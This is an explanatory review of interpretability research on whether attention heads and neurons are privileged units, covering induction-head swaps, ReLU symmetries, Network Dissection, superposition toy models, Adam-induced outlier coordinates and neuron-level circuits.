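Many behaviours involve several heads that each make sense individually. The line-width head, for example, uses the output of character-counting heads in the previous layer. Together these heads help determine when the model breaks a line, and one can explain this behaviour by explaining each head and how they connect. Luger and colleagues therefore don't count the line-breaking heads as an example of attention superposition.

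The best-known group of heads is the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a sentence with the right person's name. *HydraHead* (2026) cites this circuit, which has 26 heads in seven classes, as evidence that heads are a fine enough unit for describing complex, multi-step computations. Cao and colleagues found some of the same steps in their decomposition of the weights. In one early head, pieces that respond mainly to "John" account for much of the attention from the second "John" to the first. A later head reads the signal that a name has been repeated and writes a vector that suppresses some names. This vector affects where a third head attends when copying a name. However, they found no piece specific to "Mary", the name the model should produce.

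The evidence from these teams supports treating the head as a unit when explaining a particular task. It doesn't show that each head works only on that task, as the line-width head illustrates.

Some heads in a group may also be interchangeable. Song and colleagues selected about seven induction heads per model and randomly exchanged their QK matrices, leaving each head's OV matrix and place in the model unchanged. In GPT-2, the selected heads were spread over five layers. When the models had to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, the exchange only slightly reduced the probability of the correct tokens, but using QK matrices from heads outside the group reduced it a lot. The results were similar on three less artificial tasks, including the one with names.

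The induction heads apparently use much the same information from much the same part of the residual stream. Restricting a quarter of GPT-2's heads to a 50-dimensional subspace derived from the induction heads' QK matrices reduced copying accuracy only mildly, whereas removing that subspace reduced it heavily.

This makes it harder to argue that every head has a function of its own. But it gives no reason to divide the layer differently, because several near-copies of one part are still separate parts. The experiment didn't exchange QK and OV matrices together, so it also leaves open whether the heads move the same information. Induction heads that work equally well on these tasks may still differ on others, such as matching rhymes.

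### The search for a behaviour visible only in the sum

The clearest evidence against the head as a privileged unit would be behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. Luger and colleagues were still looking for such behaviour in May 2026, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a confirmed example from a real language model.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how a language model combines the pieces of a split word. The researchers copied the outputs of particular heads from one run of the model into another and measured how much of the gap between the runs this closed. One head closed 17 percent of the gap and two others together closed 7 percent, but all three closed 39 percent. The paper concludes that the heads act jointly.

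The heads are in the same layer, though, so their outputs add. The extra effect must arise later in the model, for instance if their small contributions together cross a threshold. All three heads write vectors that point slightly towards the standard vector for the word. This is good evidence that they contribute to one behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is visible only in their sum, because they may all be doing the same understandable thing.

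*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes attention to recent tokens that involves several heads but is already visible in one of them. Jermyn and colleagues' comparison of mixed and single-head features is evidence about a layer as a whole, and doesn't identify a behaviour to check head by head.

Researchers usually study a head by starting with the texts on which it is most active, and this might also lead them to miss features shared between heads. Luger and colleagues suggest looking for a feature that many heads carry only weakly, while each head's strongest activity has some other clear explanation. Those explanations would give researchers no reason to look for anything shared.

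## The same question about neurons

In 2013, four years before the transformer appeared, researchers were testing whether neurons are natural units. Neurons are easier to test than heads because researchers can compare a neuron with any other direction in the same layer.

### Why a nonlinearity singles out neurons

A transformer normally has a layer of neurons after each attention layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries at one position, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the output, back to the stream. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

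Suppose the weighted sums for two neurons are (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result is no longer (1, 0), so the rotation has changed the function. Without the ReLU, rotating back would have undone the first rotation.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti et al., 2026) lists the changes of coordinates that can pass through different nonlinear functions. For ReLU, one can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. Tripling a neuron's input triples its output, and dividing its output weights by three then leaves the network's output unchanged. A negative number doesn't work because ReLU keeps 2 but turns −2 into 0. For tanh, another common function, one can only reorder the neurons and change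 their signs.

The choice of function therefore determines which directions are special. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) treats the neuron axes as one example, since a different function could single out other directions.

The architecture gives the residual stream no privileged axes, because the matrices that read from it and write to it can absorb any rotation. The only exception is normalization, which depends slightly on the axes in some models.

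ReLU makes neurons hard to mix, but it doesn't always determine them. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every number z, a pair of neurons can reproduce a linear function. Three such pairs can then cancel:

ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(−z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(−z₂) − ReLU(z₁ + z₂) + ReLU(−z₁ − z₂) = 0

All six neurons are different, but their outputs cancel. Softmax heads with different QK matrices can't cancel like this, so in a single layer the function determines the heads more reliably than it determines ReLU neurons. Trained weights would rarely cancel so exactly. For deep networks, mathematicians have proved that the function determines the neurons, up to the known symmetries and some degenerate cases, when the nonlinearity is tanh or a similar S-shaped function. Shahverdi and colleagues call the ReLU case a well-known open problem. There is also no full account of deep softmax transformers.

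### Rotating a trained network

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether trained networks use the neuron axes. They worked with image classifiers, including one for handwritten digits and AlexNet, which classifies photographs. For a given neuron, they found the images outside the training data that activated it most strongly. They did the same for random directions, each of which mixes all the neurons in the layer.

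The images for a single neuron had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom of a digit, but so did the images for a random direction. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and that individual neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

They judged this by eye, without a numerical score. Looking only at the strongest examples also makes the test easy to pass. If a layer gives similar images similar activations, the images furthest along any direction will tend to resemble each other, whether or not the direction corresponds to a concept.

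Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgment with a count. They used images in which people had labelled the regions that showed any of 1,197 concepts, which were objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that recognizes places, they marked the image regions where the neuron's activation was in its top 0.5 percent. A neuron counted as a detector of a concept if the overlap between the marked and labelled regions was more than 4 percent of their combined area.

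After a random rotation, the layer's axes detected 80 percent fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation removed no information, because the next layer could have reversed it, so the loss came only from the choice of axes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the test on two versions of AlexNet, one for places and one for objects, and the number of concepts detected fell substantially in both.

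This is much better evidence than the visual comparison, but it shows only that neurons match human concepts better than random directions do. Many of the neurons could still be polysemantic, because the 4 percent threshold allows loose matches and the count includes only the best concept for each neuron.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether later layers could adapt to a rotation they couldn't simply undo. They used a small network that classified photographs into ten categories with 92 percent accuracy. They rotated the first layer's weighted sums before the nonlinear function, froze that layer, and retrained the rest. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random weights.

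A network is therefore limited in which axes it can use, but it doesn't need one particular set. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and matched their neurons as well as possible. The correlation between matched neurons hardly changed with network width, and in all but the narrowest networks it was lower than the correlation between two untrained networks. When two networks shared the same frozen first two blocks of layers, their later neurons matched much better. Similarly, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* found that retrained heads corresponded well from run to run while the rest of the model stayed fixed.

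*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a reason to expect more agreement than this. It argues that a task's constraints can be enough to produce privileged axes, and points out that image networks develop edge detectors much like those in the visual cortex. But the theory concerns minimal solutions to hard tasks, so it may not apply to wide networks that sort small photographs into ten categories.

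### One feature per neuron, or several

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested whether a privileged basis is enough to give each neuron a single meaning. The network that arranged five features in a pentagon had no nonlinear function in its hidden layer, so its features could point in any direction. In another version the hidden layer had five ReLU neurons, and the network had to store ten features and reproduce them. Each feature mattered three quarters as much as the one before. For each level of sparsity, the researchers trained 1,000 networks and examined the best one:

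| How often each feature is active | Neurons with a single feature | What the other neurons do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | Two neurons represent three features |
| 15% | 2 | Three neurons represent five features |
| 12% | 1 | Four neurons represent six features |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | Five neurons represent eight features |
| 4% or less | 0 | Each feature has its own pair of neurons |

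The architecture is the same in every row, so the neuron axes are equally privileged throughout. Only the data changes, yet the number of neurons with a single meaning falls from five to none. Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately therefore doesn't make the neuron the unit of meaning.

The axes still have an effect when every neuron is polysemantic. In the last row, each feature activates exactly two neurons, and five neurons form ten pairs. Without a privileged basis, one would expect each feature to involve all five neurons to varying degrees.

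The main weakness of this toy model is that the ReLU does nothing useful. If the hidden layer had bias terms, the network would use them to keep its neurons positive, where ReLU has no effect. Real networks need their nonlinear functions, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply to them.

Neurons in language models often have several meanings. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites 2020 work by Mor Geva and colleagues, who found that the neurons they examined in a small language model responded to about 3.6 recognizable patterns each. Another small model has a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

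### Axes that come from training

The residual stream is the opposite case, because its design gives no coordinate a special role. But Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. If the coordinates were arbitrary, a strong feature would normally spread over all of them instead of producing an extreme value in one.

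In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of width 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates went above 6 or below −6 at some point in the test data. They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of a vector are much larger than the rest. A vector pointing in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3. The model's vectors had a much higher kurtosis, but randomly rotating them brought it to almost exactly 3.

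They then worked through the possible causes. Changing the normalization so that it no longer depended on the axes didn't remove the large values. Rotating all the weights of the trained model barely changed its predictions, which made rounding errors in the arithmetic an unlikely cause. The most informative experiment put fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream during training:

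- With the same rotation everywhere, the large values appeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their computations, but not in those of the stream.
- With a different rotation for every read and write, the large values almost disappeared.

Both models predicted text as well as an ordinary one. So the effect seems to build up when many layers share the same coordinates, and it isn't needed for good predictions. The main remaining suspected cause was the Adam optimizer, which adjusts each weight separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. The researchers did not call this conclusive.

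Later experiments added evidence that Adam causes the privileged axes. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reproduced the effect in a model with only 12 million parameters, then trained the model with stochastic gradient descent, which has no such adjustment, and the privileged axes did not appear. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its adjustments in rotated coordinates, which nearly eliminated the extreme values.

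Researchers still disagree about what the large values do. *S2D* (2026) argues that their size is mostly an artifact of training, because models can do without them. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that, in a set of modern language models, they generally help predict frequent tokens. Both can be right, since training may favour certain axes for reasons unrelated to the task, and the model may then learn to use them.

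The preference for particular axes also extends beyond a few extreme values. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared the residual streams of 12 language models with three kinds of target: the coordinates of other models, the brain activity of people reading sentences, and linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. For each target, they chose the coordinate that correlated best with it, then measured the correlation on new examples. They repeated this after randomly rotating the model's coordinates.

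The original coordinates did slightly better. The average correlation between one model and each of the others was 0.27, and rotation reduced it to 0.25. The drop was small but occurred in all 12 comparisons. Rotation also weakened the match with brain activity by 17 percent in one experiment and 27 percent in another. For linguistic properties, the average loss was between 0.02 and 0.05, depending on the property.

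Coordinates with very large values may account for part of this, because a rotation spreads them over all the new axes. The researchers did leave out some tokens whose extreme activations had inflated their results. They also found that most of the effect comes from training. In models of five sizes, the average advantage over random axes grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end.

De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that gave the best match. It matched other models and linguistic properties much better than the original coordinates did, and a single rotation worked about equally well for all the linguistic tasks. They call the original axes "partially canonical", meaning better than random but far from the best available. This makes it harder to treat "privileged" as a property that a set of axes either has or lacks.

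### Circuits made of neurons

By the early 2020s, many researchers had given up on neurons as units and turned to learned features, such as those found by sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this was premature. They looked for the smallest set of parts that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". They ranked the parts by estimated effect, kept the top ones, and replaced each remaining part's activation with its average.

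Earlier studies usually treated the coordinates of a neuron layer's output as the "neurons". These coordinates belong to the residual stream, and each mixes contributions from all the neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. The two descriptions differ only by a matrix multiplication, so the choice of axes can greatly change the size of a circuit.

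Neurons still performed somewhat worse than sparse autoencoder features, but a better way of estimating each part's effect closed the gap. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position, were then enough to reproduce the model's choices almost perfectly. The model has about 459,000 neurons. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar. Neurons also avoid the reconstruction error of learned features, because they are part of the original model.

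In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. When they suppressed the group for Texas, the model named capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases.

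These results show that neurons can be useful units for explaining a task, but not that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron that responds to both state capitals and Korean text would appear to respond only to state capitals in a test that contains no Korean. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire goes further and argues that neurons and their circuits are already "clean". De Varda and colleagues point out that an axis can be privileged without having a single meaning.

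The neuron circuits also provide little information about heads. Arora and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed when they estimate how one neuron affects another, and they leave the attention layers intact in their circuits. So a list of neurons doesn't explain why the model attends where it does.

### Comparing neurons with heads

A layer of GPT-2 small has far more neurons than heads, but each head is a much larger unit:

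| | Neurons | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear step | A function of one number | A softmax over a row of scores |
| Units per layer | 3,072 | 12 |
| Directions that one unit can write | 1 | 64 |
| Dimensions of linear changes | 9,437,184 | 589,824 |
| Dimensions that preserve the function | 3,072 with ReLU | 49,152 |

The last two rows describe changes to the neurons' activations and to the heads' value coordinates. GPT-2 small uses a smoother function than ReLU, and that smoother function doesn't allow even the positive scalings.

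The neuron experiments support the case for heads in one respect. In image networks, neurons matched concepts far better than random directions did, even though neurons are often polysemantic. A head could likewise have several functions and still be a much better unit than an arbitrary slice of its layer.

Researchers could test this in GPT-2 small, whose twelve heads together produce 768 numbers at each position before the output matrix. They could rotate these numbers at random, split them into twelve new blocks of 64, and check whether the original blocks match known behaviours better than the new ones. The output matrix could undo the rotation, so the model would still compute the same function.

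De Varda and colleagues compared random, original and best axes, but Jermyn and colleagues' experiment with single-head and mixed features has no random baseline. It measures how far heads fall short of the best mixtures, but not how much better they are than random ones. One could train a third version in which each feature must use one of a few fixed random mixtures of heads. If this version did much worse than the single-head version, heads would be privileged in the trained model, even though they aren't the best possible units. If it did about as well, the division into heads would have little to do with how the layer organizes its behaviours.

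The neuron evidence weakens the argument from the softmax. ReLU leaves only one in 3,072 of the dimensions in which one could change the neurons' coordinates, while the softmax leaves one in twelve for the values. If the tighter constraint doesn't stop neurons from becoming polysemantic, there is no reason to expect the looser one to limit each head to a single function.

As in the residual stream, Adam adjusts each query, key and value weight separately, so training might favour particular coordinates inside a head even though the function doesn't single them out. The rotation experiments suggest that this effect would be small. The large values in the residual stream almost disappeared when layers no longer shared coordinates, and in an ordinary attention layer each head's internal coordinates are used only by that head.

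The analogy between heads and neurons fails for superposition, because a head can write each kind of information in its own direction and a neuron can't. A layer with more features than neurons has to use superposition to represent them all. A layer with 100 attention behaviours and twelve heads doesn't have to, because its heads have 768 output directions between them.

The layer may run short of attention patterns, since twelve heads can produce only twelve at each position. The relevant number for heads is therefore how many different patterns the layer needs at a single position, which existing counts of features don't measure.
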